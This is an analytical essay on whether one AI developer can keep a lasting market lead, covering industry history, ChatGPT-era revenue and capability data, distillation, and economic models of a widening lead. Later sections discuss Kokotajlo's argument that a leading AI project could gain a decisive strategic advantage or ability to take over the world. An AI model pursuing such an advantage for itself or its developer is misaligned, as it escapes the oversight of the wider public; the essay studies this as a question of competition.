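Scale explains how few firms remain in an industry better than it explains which firms lead. High fixed costs reduced the makers of large jets to two and the main makers of DRAM to three, but they didn't determine which firms those would be. Ford, Douglas and the Japanese memory makers all lost their leads to competitors that had once been much smaller.

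Patents did the least to protect leaders. The owners of the Selden patent lost in court, the Wrights won in court but still fell behind, and AT&T had to license the transistor to everyone. Bell's telephone business, one of the four successful pioneers in Golder and Tellis's study, is a partial exception. It came to dominate only after settling a patent dispute with Western Union. Golder and Tellis say the settlement cost Bell 20 percent of its revenue for 17 years.

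Spillovers and departing staff helped create new rivals, especially in cars and chips. Olds's suppliers and Fairchild's engineers built stronger companies than the ones they had worked with. But other leaders lost to existing companies, as Douglas did to Boeing and Netscape to Microsoft. General Motors kept its lead for 77 years even though its rivals could study what it did. Spillovers therefore seem to prevent monopoly more reliably than they displace the leader.

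General Motors and Samsung lost first place after buyers began to want a different product, small cars in General Motors' case and fast memory for AI chips in Samsung's. Douglas had lost its lead in airliners the same way when airlines turned to jets. *The Dynamics of Standing Still* (Sull, 1999) describes the same problem at Firestone, a leading American tyre maker, when radial tyres arrived. Its managers responded to the threat by doing more of what had made the company successful. UCLA Anderson Review cites a 2016 study in which the European mobile phone companies that pioneered second-generation networks also lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

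Technological change is easy to overrate as an explanation for why leaders fall, because technology is always changing and a historian can usually find some change shortly before any leader's fall. A fair test would also count the changes that leaders survived. Intel has survived dozens of new generations of processors, and Gillette stayed ahead in razors by replacing its own products before competitors could.

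Governments were better at creating rivals than at removing leaders. Japan protected Toyota from Ford and General Motors, and European governments funded Airbus, which eventually ended Boeing's long lead. American judges ruled that Microsoft and Google had broken the law, but neither has had to split up. Governments can also protect leaders. Kato and Honjo found that market leadership tended to last longer in Japanese industries with legal cartels, in which the state allowed competitors to cooperate.

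Eight markets are too few to separate the effects of these causes, particularly since several causes usually operated together. The markets are also not independent, because Intel led two of them and Google leads two. All four industries became large and famous, so the comparison has its own survivorship bias. It leaves out products that never found many customers, whose early leaders presumably disappeared with them. Five of the eight longest leads are still running, so their final length is unknown.

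The results also depend on how researchers define a market. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a handbook chapter by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, notes that researchers may treat a new generation of a product, or its sale in a new region, as a separate market. Samsung led the DRAM market as a whole for three decades, but no lead lasted more than a few years if each generation of DRAM counts as a separate market. Facebook has led social networks since 2008, but its lead is much smaller if TikTok is in the same market. Golder and Tellis warn that any leader could count as a pioneer if its market is defined narrowly enough.

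### Ding's argument about adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that leading a new industry matters less than people think, even when the lead lasts. In Stanford HAI's 2022 interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, he said that countries gained more by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, across many industries than by dominating the fastest-growing industries of their time, such as cotton textiles or chemicals. The usual view is that countries become powerful by dominating those fast-growing industries.

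One of his examples is a cheap method of making wrought iron that Britain developed in the late 1700s. Iron was never a large share of British exports and brought no great monopoly profits. Its main effect on growth came after about 1815, when iron machines had spread through the rest of the economy.

His other main example is the United States between 1870 and 1914. Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and built very sophisticated machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. But American manufacturers adopted them in far more industries and used them to make interchangeable parts. Ding attributes this to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers, and Germany's had weak links with industry. In the United States, a law that funded new universities helped raise their number from fewer than 20 to more than a hundred within a few decades, and many of them trained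 engineers.

Ding's argument is about countries, so it does not contradict the forecast that one AI developer will dominate its market. A single company could sell AI to the whole world while the countries that used it best gained the most economically. The argument is more relevant to whether a monopoly would give the developer power. If national strength comes from thousands of firms learning to use a technology, a developer that sells its models widely also strengthens those who might oppose it. That would not apply to a company that kept its best systems for itself, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

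An essay published by the technology company O'Reilly in 2026 extends Ding's argument from countries to companies. It predicts that companies will win by getting ordinary employees to use AI throughout their work and share what they learn, whichever model they buy. O'Reilly sells training for this purpose. The essay is mostly about companies that buy AI from developers, so it offers little evidence about whether one developer will pull ahead of the others.

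The essay also claims that no company or country can keep a foundational technology to itself for long, because everybody needs it. Strong demand gives others a reason to compete, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed. For example, ASML is still the only supplier of machines that every maker of the most advanced chips needs.

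## AI developers since the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a year later it was well ahead of its rivals in model quality, users and revenue. Four years after the release, it still has the most users, but Anthropic has more revenue, and the two companies' best public models are about equally capable.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) recounts that researchers at Google, not OpenAI, designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. But OpenAI was the first company to bet on language models, starting with GPT-1 in 2018. The market it came to lead was tiny, with estimated sales of $3 billion in 2023. Netscape and MySpace also led their markets before most eventual customers had joined.

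### Capability

OpenAI had its clearest lead with GPT-4, released in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra called that lead significant in their first draft, from September 2023. By November 2024 they counted 16 developers whose models surpassed the original GPT-4, and anyone could download several of these models.

Their count uses a public leaderboard called LMSYS. Visitors send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores with a formula that chess players use. The chance that model A beats model B is

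P = 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

where Δ is A's score minus B's. The table gives the scores of each leading developer's best model on 4 November 2024, and the chance that OpenAI's best model would beat it.

| Model | Score | OpenAI's chance of winning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's best | 1340 | – |
| Google DeepMind's best | 1303 | 55 |
| xAI's best | 1290 | 57 |
| Anthropic's best | 1286 | 58 |
| The original GPT-4 | 1186 | 71 |

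The top four were very close. But OpenAI's best model would have lost 29 of every 100 contests even to the company's 20-month-old GPT-4. An old model can answer many everyday requests well, so these scores probably understate the differences on hard problems.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it was in the top three of the public ranking. Anthropic briefly took first place in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 came out, and Google took it in August. OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after a rival passed it. It may have been able to respond so quickly because it was holding a better model back, in which case the ranking understated its lead.

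The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, uses a different measure that includes price. A model is on the "economic frontier" if no cheaper model is as good. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and models typically stayed there for only a few months. This is good evidence of competition, but it does not show that eight developers could match the best model, because a cheap and fairly weak model can be on the frontier.

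OpenAI and Anthropic were tied for the lead in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that their best public models both scored about 174 on an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many tests. The two models' list prices were also the same.

Open-weight models have closely followed the best closed models. Meta's first Llama model, released in February 2023, was clearly behind them. By November 2024 a later Llama scored 1267 on the LMSYS leaderboard, a score at which it would lose to OpenAI's best model in about 60 percent of comparisons. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies and are still some months behind.

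All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Evidence about those is rare, but one example is the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026. The statement reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

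The joint statement makes it less likely that either company had a long secret lead over the other, since both had models that could help with the same kind of difficult research. It doesn't establish that the companies were level, because the announcement could have looked the same if one had found its weakness six months before the other. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the two discoveries were equally hard or how much human help each model needed. There is also a selection effect, because the companies would have had no reason to issue a joint statement if only one had found anything. The statement gives no information about Google or the Chinese developers.

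### Users

By OpenAI's own count, the number of people who use ChatGPT each week rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. Its competitors grew faster from a smaller base. 凤凰网科技's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) gives these estimates for May 2026 from Sensor Tower, a company that measures the use of apps:

| Assistant | Monthly users | Share (%) |
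|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 1.1 billion | 46.4 |
| Google's Gemini | 662 million | 27.7 |
| Anthropic's Claude | 245 million | 10.3 |

Every other assistant had less than 5 percent. ChatGPT's share fell below half of the market sometime between January and the end of May, and the news came out in June.

ChatGPT's share could fall below 50 percent without ChatGPT losing users. Mouhsine (2026), in *ChatGPT's market share falls below 50% for the first time*, notes that the use of assistants was still growing overall. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion for all three, so Sensor Tower seems to have added up the users of every assistant, which counts a person who uses two of them twice. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and 60 of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls from 100 to 62.5 percent, although all 100 still use it.

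Many people use more than one AI assistant. In *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) think this makes a winner-take-all outcome less likely, and they contrast it with browsers, where most people kept to a single default. ChatGPT's 46 percent share is also far below the shares that Internet Explorer and Google search reached. The market is still concentrated, with the three largest assistants accounting for 89 percent of the time people spent in assistant apps.

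Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI among business customers, according to surveys by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The surveys measure how much companies spend on building language models into their own software. OpenAI had 50 percent of this spending in 2023, and Anthropic had 12 percent. In the 2026 survey, cited in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic 2026), Anthropic had 55 percent, nearly double OpenAI's share. Menlo gains if Anthropic looks successful, but Anthropic's revenue growth is consistent with the survey. Pejic adds that the survey understates Google's position, because many businesses get Google's AI as part of its office software and cloud services.

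### Revenue

At the end of 2023, ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products accounted for 39 percent of spending on generative AI, according to figures in Korinek and Vipra's paper. Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, accounted for another 30 percent. Google was second among developers, with 7 percent. So OpenAI's technology supplied more than two-thirds of the market, a larger share than Ford had of American car sales in 1921.

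Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026. The table shows each company's revenue in billions of dollars. "About" marks a figure calculated from a reported growth rate.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 1.4 | about 3.5 |
| January to March 2026 | about 4.7 | about 5.7 |
| April to June 2026 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| July to September 2026 | 17.0 | 10.0 |

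Anthropic's revenue figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public, and its filing of 2 November confirmed the total that Lipschultz and Metz (2026) had reported in August in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*. OpenAI is still private, and its latest figure comes from an investor call. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) cites an anonymous person familiar with the matter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects three press reports that agree on the figure.

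The two companies also count sales differently, which caused some confusion. News outlets reported in September that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $70 billion, and two weeks later that it had $50 billion. Annualised revenue takes recent sales, often those of a single month, and projects them over a year. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains the difference. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Claude, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI had given investors the higher number so that they could compare it with Anthropic's. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* mentions a figure of $68 billion, which also counted partner sales in full.

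OpenAI's figure for September is $50 billion under its usual method and roughly $70 billion for a comparison with Anthropic. (Parekh's figure of about $70 billion in late November is instead the level that OpenAI's revenue was heading towards.) If the same ratio of 1.4 applied to the whole third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would become $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink from 70 percent to 21 percent. The same adjustment for the second quarter gives OpenAI about $9.4 billion, so the leader still changes after the adjustment.

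Anthropic's focus on businesses fairly clearly explains how it earned so much revenue with less than a quarter of ChatGPT's users. People spent about $4.2 billion in AI apps in the first half of 2026, by Sensor Tower's estimate, while Anthropic and OpenAI together took in nearly $29 billion, much of it from businesses. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion by early June.

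Anthropic's lead may not last. Its growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18 percent to almost 50 percent, helped by new models and large price cuts. But OpenAI is spending heavily to grow. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or 109 percent of revenue, whereas Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of 15 percent of revenue and a small loss before adjustments.

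Google cannot be placed in this ranking because its parent company, Alphabet, does not publish Gemini's revenue separately, and much of Google's AI revenue is included in what customers pay for its cloud services, office software and advertisements.

### How rivals catch up

Departing employees created OpenAI's strongest competitor, Anthropic, as had happened to earlier companies in Detroit and Silicon Valley. They left because they disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction, and Klepper found similar disagreements behind spin-offs from carmakers. Two more of OpenAI's leaders have since started companies, Ilya Sutskever in 2024 and Mira Murati in 2025. But new companies usually have to pay a premium to attract researchers, who prefer to work where they have plenty of computing power and good colleagues.

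Published research gave every developer the same starting point. OpenAI could read Google's transformer paper, and most laboratories shared their findings about model design quite freely until ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake. They publish much less now, but secrecy has not always delayed competitors for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without disclosing the details of its training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and published the model's weights and an account of its training.

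A follower can also learn directly from the leader's product through distillation. The follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In November 2024 OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models produce. At that price, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost $10,000. By comparison, the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million.

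Distillation doesn't save a follower all of that larger sum, because the follower's model must already be good enough to learn from the answers. Early attempts were disappointing. Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but little of its knowledge. Distilling the reasoning of newer models works better. DeepSeek made several small open-weight models much better at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with R1.

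In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers can close such accounts or hide a model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. The only complete protection is to stop selling the model, but a leader that depends on sales to pay for its next model can't easily do that.

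Customers can also switch easily. A person who uses ChatGPT gains almost nothing when someone else joins, so AI lacks the network effect that protected Facebook. A business that has built a model into its software has to test any replacement, but it can often reuse the same instructions with modest changes. Charles River Associates' *Contested ground* also finds that the economics of generative AI differ meaningfully from those of social networks and other internet businesses of the 2000s. Habit still matters, though, and may get stronger as assistants remember more about each user.

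### Computing power, money and distribution

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on computing, and OpenAI about $750 billion. These contracts secure chips and data centres that competitors then cannot use. They also put the companies that sign them at risk, because most of the money is due whether or not they find enough customers. Anthropic's commitments are more than 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

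Few organisations can raise this kind of money. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic had raised $65 billion from private investors shortly before June 2026, and Pejic puts the proceeds of its November share sale at $107 billion, including a private placement. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Pejic thinks this could end its chances, since investors who can buy shares in a nearly profitable company have little reason to pay a high price for one with huge losses. But private investors still valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, so it is not short of backers yet.

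Google needs neither kind of investor because it can pay for AI out of its advertising profits. It also designs its own AI chips and can put Gemini in front of billions of people through its search engine and Android phones. Chan and colleagues point out that these advantages matter more for chatbots than they did for browsers. Another person using Chrome costs Google almost nothing, but a model has to do new calculations for every answer. A company that makes its own chips and has other income can afford to give away more answers than one that rents its computers.

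User data seems to protect the leading AI developer less than it protected the leader in search. Developers can train on people's conversations, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider this the main source of improvement. They cite work by Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind. This happens when each additional batch of data improves a model much less than the one before, so the follower gains more from its first million users than the leader does from its next million.

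### The argument about concentration

Korinek and Vipra nevertheless worry that AI could end up like the internet markets of the early 2000s, where years of losses ended in a shakeout that left one or a few dominant companies. This could happen in AI because training a model has a large fixed cost, which its developer can spread over many uses. They add that a better model may help its developer build the next one, which would make these advantages much more powerful.

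Their main concern is that the cost of a leading model grows so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. Spending on computing to train the largest models grew about 3.1-fold a year over 15 years. But they accept that the market is growing too, and in 2024 they did not know whether costs or the market would grow faster.

The AI market has grown quickly so far. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined quarterly revenue rose more than fivefold, from about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $27 billion a year later. Even at Anthropic's slower recent growth rate of 47 percent a quarter, sales would more than quadruple in a year.

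The level of spending is more worrying than its growth. In the textbook model of sunk costs, a second firm can survive only if each firm's fixed cost is less than one-fourth of total sales. With total sales of $27 billion in the quarter, that limit is just under $7 billion. OpenAI's revenue and adjusted loss imply costs of about $21 billion in the same quarter, so if more than a third of this went on research and training, only one such developer could survive in the model. That result is too pessimistic, because the sales total omits Google and much of today's spending is for AI models that will be sold in a larger market. Anthropic also came close to covering its costs while competing with OpenAI. Still, the present number of big developers depends on sales continuing to grow very quickly.

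Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, expect the market to stay competitive because of fast following, in which competitors soon match whatever the leader achieves. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends $1 billion on a model and earns $2 billion a year above running costs until rivals match it. If rivals take a year, the developer doubles its money. If they take four months, it earns about $670 million before competition pushes the price down, and it never recovers the rest of its investment. It then has no profit from that model with which to outspend its rivals on the next one.

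The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. This suggests that developers faced competition, since a monopolist would have had little reason to cut prices that fast.

Fast following could also reduce the number of developers. If leaders cannot recover their costs, investors may eventually stop funding new models, which would leave only companies with other income, such as Google. Followers also have to pay for their own training. If that cost rises along with the cost of leading, there may be few followers, even if they are only months behind. This seems to be roughly what has happened, as developers imitate each other quickly but joining them is expensive.

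*Generative AI* (2026), a study by the consultancy RBB Economics for the trade association CCIA, reached a more confident conclusion. It examined the industry up to October 2026 and found that prices were falling steeply, competitors kept overtaking market leaders, and start-ups were winning most of the new revenue from AI applications. It recommends vigilance instead of broad regulation in advance. CCIA's members include Google, Amazon and Meta, all of which would prefer less regulation. The study's findings about prices and changing leaders agree with the OECD's, so its sponsorship is a better reason to doubt the recommendation than to doubt the findings.

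Küsters and Kullas (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, a paper for a European think tank. They too see efficient open models spreading, but they consider access to computing power the most serious bottleneck. The OECD takes a position between the two. It finds lively competition among developers but much less among suppliers of chips and cloud computing, and warns that a few companies that own everything from data centres to apps could favour their own models. Microsoft's victory over Netscape is a reason to take that warning seriously.

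### Anthropic's 2023 prediction

In its 2023 investor deck, Anthropic proposed spending about $1 billion over 18 months on a much more capable model, and suggested that whoever had the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead to catch. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the best models in 2025 and are still in front at the end of 2026, as investors would have expected from the deck. Pejic writes that Meta and xAI, which have both spent enormous sums, lack influence in the market.

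It is too early to say the prediction was right, because it concerned the models that come after those of 2026, and few of them exist yet. Evidence so far supports it only weakly. If the leaders were becoming impossible to catch, their lead over everyone else should be growing, but open-weight models are still only months behind. The deck also referred to companies in the plural, so its prediction would come true if three developers stayed ahead of the rest for a decade, even if none of them had a monopoly.

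Anthropic's own rise gives some reason to doubt the prediction. It was fourth on the leaderboard in November 2024 and had about two-fifths of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, but it was ahead in the second quarter of 2026. This is consistent with the prediction, which was that rivals would become unable to catch up in 2025 or 2026. Still, it would be a striking coincidence if leads became permanent just after Anthropic had gained one.

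### Whether a shakeout has begun

AI is far from its shakeout by the measure that Gort and Klepper used. The OECD counted nine developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of models on the market rose from 22 to 453. Many more firms are entering than leaving, which is the second of their five stages. The data may somewhat exaggerate the increase, because the model-tracking company that supplied them may have become more thorough over time. ChatGPT is only four years old, whereas the typical product in Agarwal's study took 25 years to reach its largest number of producers.

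By contrast, some well-funded developers that were trying to build the very best models dropped out early. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think these start-ups had realised how few companies the market could support. The start-ups continued to exist on paper, so a simple count of firms would not show that they had dropped out.

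Two commentators, Parekh and Pejic, went further in late 2026 and declared the race nearly over. Writing eight days apart, both called it a contest between two companies, but Parekh named Anthropic and OpenAI, while Pejic named Anthropic and Google. Forecasts of which companies will survive in a young industry have usually been poor.

A fall in investment would be the most likely trigger for a wider shakeout. University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could all grow at once because the market was expanding, and cautions that they may not coexist so easily once growth slows and capital becomes scarce. The five largest American technology companies spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected $660 billion for 2026. If that money ran out, developers with large losses and no other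 business would be in trouble first. OpenAI fits that description better than Anthropic or Google, even though it still has more users than either.

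## Whether AI that does AI research would break the pattern

A shakeout would leave fewer AI developers, but the survivors could still keep overtaking one another. People who expect a permanent lead usually argue that an AI model can help build its successor, which earlier products such as the Model T could not do. It can write code, run experiments and suggest changes to the next model. If the best model speeds up research the most, its owner might improve faster than everyone else and keep extending its lead.

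Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips for decades, so this kind of feedback isn't entirely new. But every chipmaker could buy those computers, so the benefit never belonged to one firm. To break the historical pattern, AI would have to speed up research a great deal, and the leader's rivals would have to miss out on most of the speed-up.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

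In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI developed gradually. He accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times as fast. He estimated that a great power of the past two centuries would have needed to be about 30 years ahead of everyone else to conquer them. He thought the Germany of 1939, for example, could have defeated the whole world of 1910.

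If progress becomes ten times as fast, what used to take 30 years takes three. At 100 times the speed, it takes less than four months. A lead of between four months and three years might therefore be enough for a decisive advantage, and technology companies quite often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a gradual takeoff would give one project such an advantage.

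One reader doubted the German example, arguing that the tanks of 1939 would soon have run out of fuel because the world of 1910 could not have supplied enough. An AI developer would have a similar problem. Even if its software were 30 years ahead, it would still depend on current chip factories and power stations.

The argument also depends on how fast ideas leak. Britain tried to stop its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could do better, since it would have to keep its secrets within one organisation for months or a few years, rather than within a whole economy for decades. He also expected leaks to speed up much less than research. Suppose a secret takes a year to reach a rival, which leaves the rival one year of progress behind. If research becomes ten times as fast and the leak still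 takes a year, the rival will be behind by ten years of progress at the old pace.

He admitted he was unsure about this, since AI could also make spying easier. A spy who steals a model's weights gets the result of years of research at once, without having to learn each idea separately.

Christiano raised a different objection, that a project that keeps its technology to itself still has to buy computers and electricity, and competitors that sell their technology will have more money for both. Kokotajlo answered that investors or a rich parent company can support a project for years. Another reader suggested that a developer could sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Most AI developers now do this, although rivals can still learn something by training their own models on the AI's answers, a technique called distillation.

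### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo noticed a mistake a few months later and eventually withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas only the leader has, and the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present position.

For example, suppose every project gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If research then becomes ten times as fast, every project gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 such ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

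How much the lead shrinks depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If every project keeps all its ideas secret and finds new ones faster the more it has, the lead, measured in time, does not shrink. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Similarly, if each project doubles its ideas every year, a leader with 200 ideas and a follower with 100 will have 1,600 and 800 after three years. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind.

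Kokotajlo thought it more realistic that a leader would get most of its new ideas, perhaps 90 percent, from public discoveries, which would also help the follower. If the leader gained 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public, it might find 100 of its own while the follower found 90. After three years, the leader's initial 300-idea lead would have grown to 330, which is still only about four months of progress.

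It isn't obvious which measure matters more for power. When a reader suggested that the ability to take over the world might depend on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo answered "maybe". On that view, his original argument survives if projects make most of their own progress, because the gap in ideas becomes huge. If most progress comes from outside the project, the argument fails on either measure. It therefore depends most on the share of progress that the leader makes by itself and keeps secret.

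Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than with earlier technologies. He guessed that a corporation doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could gain one. In *AI 2027*, most of OpenBrain's speed-up comes from its own unreleased systems, so it is more like the accelerating cars than the cars in the wind.

### Sytsma's model of a widening lead

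In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models the disagreement mathematically by comparing two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback widens its lead until the follower cannot restore the balance. A lead of any size can qualify if it keeps growing, but not if it is shrinking.

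The model follows two main gaps. Δx measures how much better the leader's AI is, and Δz measures how much more the leader's economy uses AI. Both are natural logarithms of ratios, so a gap of 0 means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 1.39 means four times. When computing hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, the gaps change each year by

change in Δx = λxΔx + βΔz

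change in Δz = ρΔx + λzΔz

λx is the effect of the technology gap on itself. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying and doing its own research, and positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than that. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. λz is the equivalent for deployment. β measures how much AI improves through wider use, which produces data and experience, and ρ measures how much better AI increases its use.

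To see whether the lead grows, suppose that both gaps change at the same proportional rate r. The change in Δx is then rΔx and the change in Δz is rΔz, so

(r − λx)Δx = βΔz

(r − λz)Δz = ρΔx

Multiplying the two equations and cancelling the gaps gives (r − λx)(r − λz) = βρ, or

r² − (λx + λz)r + (λxλz − βρ) = 0

The two solutions for r add up to λx + λz, and their product is λxλz − βρ. The gaps close only if both solutions are negative, which requires a negative sum and a positive product. The lead therefore widens if

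λx + λz > 0 or βρ > λxλz

The condition on βρ can hold even when each gap would shrink by itself, because better AI and wider use reinforce each other, and this effect can outweigh the follower's efforts to catch up.

Sytsma gives the parameters for several imaginary futures. The table applies the conditions to three of them, assuming plentiful hardware. The last column shows how the logarithmic gaps change in the long run.

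| Case | λx | λz | β | ρ | βρ | λxλz | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0625 | halves about every 4 years |
| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.04 | doubles about every year |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 | doubles about every 5 years |

In the scaling wall case, 0.005 is less than 0.0625, so the lead disappears, as it did for most early leaders in cars and aircraft. In the flywheel case, 0.81 is far more than 0.04, so the lead grows. The gap is measured as a logarithm, so if it doubles every year, a leader that starts out twice as good is four times as good after one year and 16 times as good after two.

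The flywheel case requires very strong feedback. With β at 0.9, using AI twice as much as its rival would by itself improve the relative quality of a bloc's AI by 87 percent a year. Korinek and Vipra think user data is not the main source of improvement in AI models, which suggests a much lower figure.

A shortage of hardware changes the result, since the leader can then use only as much AI as its data centres can run. The hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap, and it grows when the leader spends its higher income on more computers. If μ is the strength of that reinvestment and λh is the effect of the hardware gap on itself, the main condition for a widening lead becomes

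βμ > λx(λh + μ)

For the flywheel case, Sytsma sets μ at 0.1 and λh at −0.2, so 0.09 exceeds 0.02 and the lead still widens, but it now takes about four and a half years to double instead of one. In another case, which Sytsma calls a stable gap, the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful but shrinks very slowly when hardware is scarce. A chip shortage can therefore protect a follower, unless the leader is rich enough to buy most of the chips.

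### What the simulations can and cannot tell us

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap closed in about 20 percent of the runs. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the remaining runs the lead also widened, but usually slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only 30 percent richer than the follower.

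A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead widened. When investment responded quickly, a three-month head start produced a 100-fold gap in 46 percent of runs, and a two-year head start produced one in 62 percent. The share of runs in which the gap closed stayed between 20 and 22 percent.

Research was self-reinforcing (λx was positive) in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Another 80 runs reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and two through the flywheel. Sytsma's shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to that gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing research and 14.5 years without it.

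These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62 percent of the values were positive. Because λz was always negative and βρ cannot be below zero, every positive λx makes λxλz negative and meets the condition for a widening lead. Most of the runs therefore diverged whatever values the other parameters took.

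The gap closed in a little over half of the runs with a negative λx. If Sytsma had drawn λx from between −0.30 and 0.10 instead, the gap would have closed in about 42 percent of all runs, twice the actual share. Sytsma presents the results as a guide to how the competition might work, not as a forecast.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* By their estimate, better software has recently been doubling what developers can do with a given amount of computing power about every six months. They think that automating AI research could plausibly make this progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma uses a fourfold speed-up, and assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying by the follower. The current rate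 of progress is about 1.4 a year in logarithms, so

λx ≈ 0.5 × 0.25 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

This calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research. If automation sped up the leader's research fourfold and the follower's threefold, the 3 in the formula would become 1, and λx would be about 0.18. If both sped up equally, automation would give the leader no advantage, and the follower's efforts to catch up would make λx negative.

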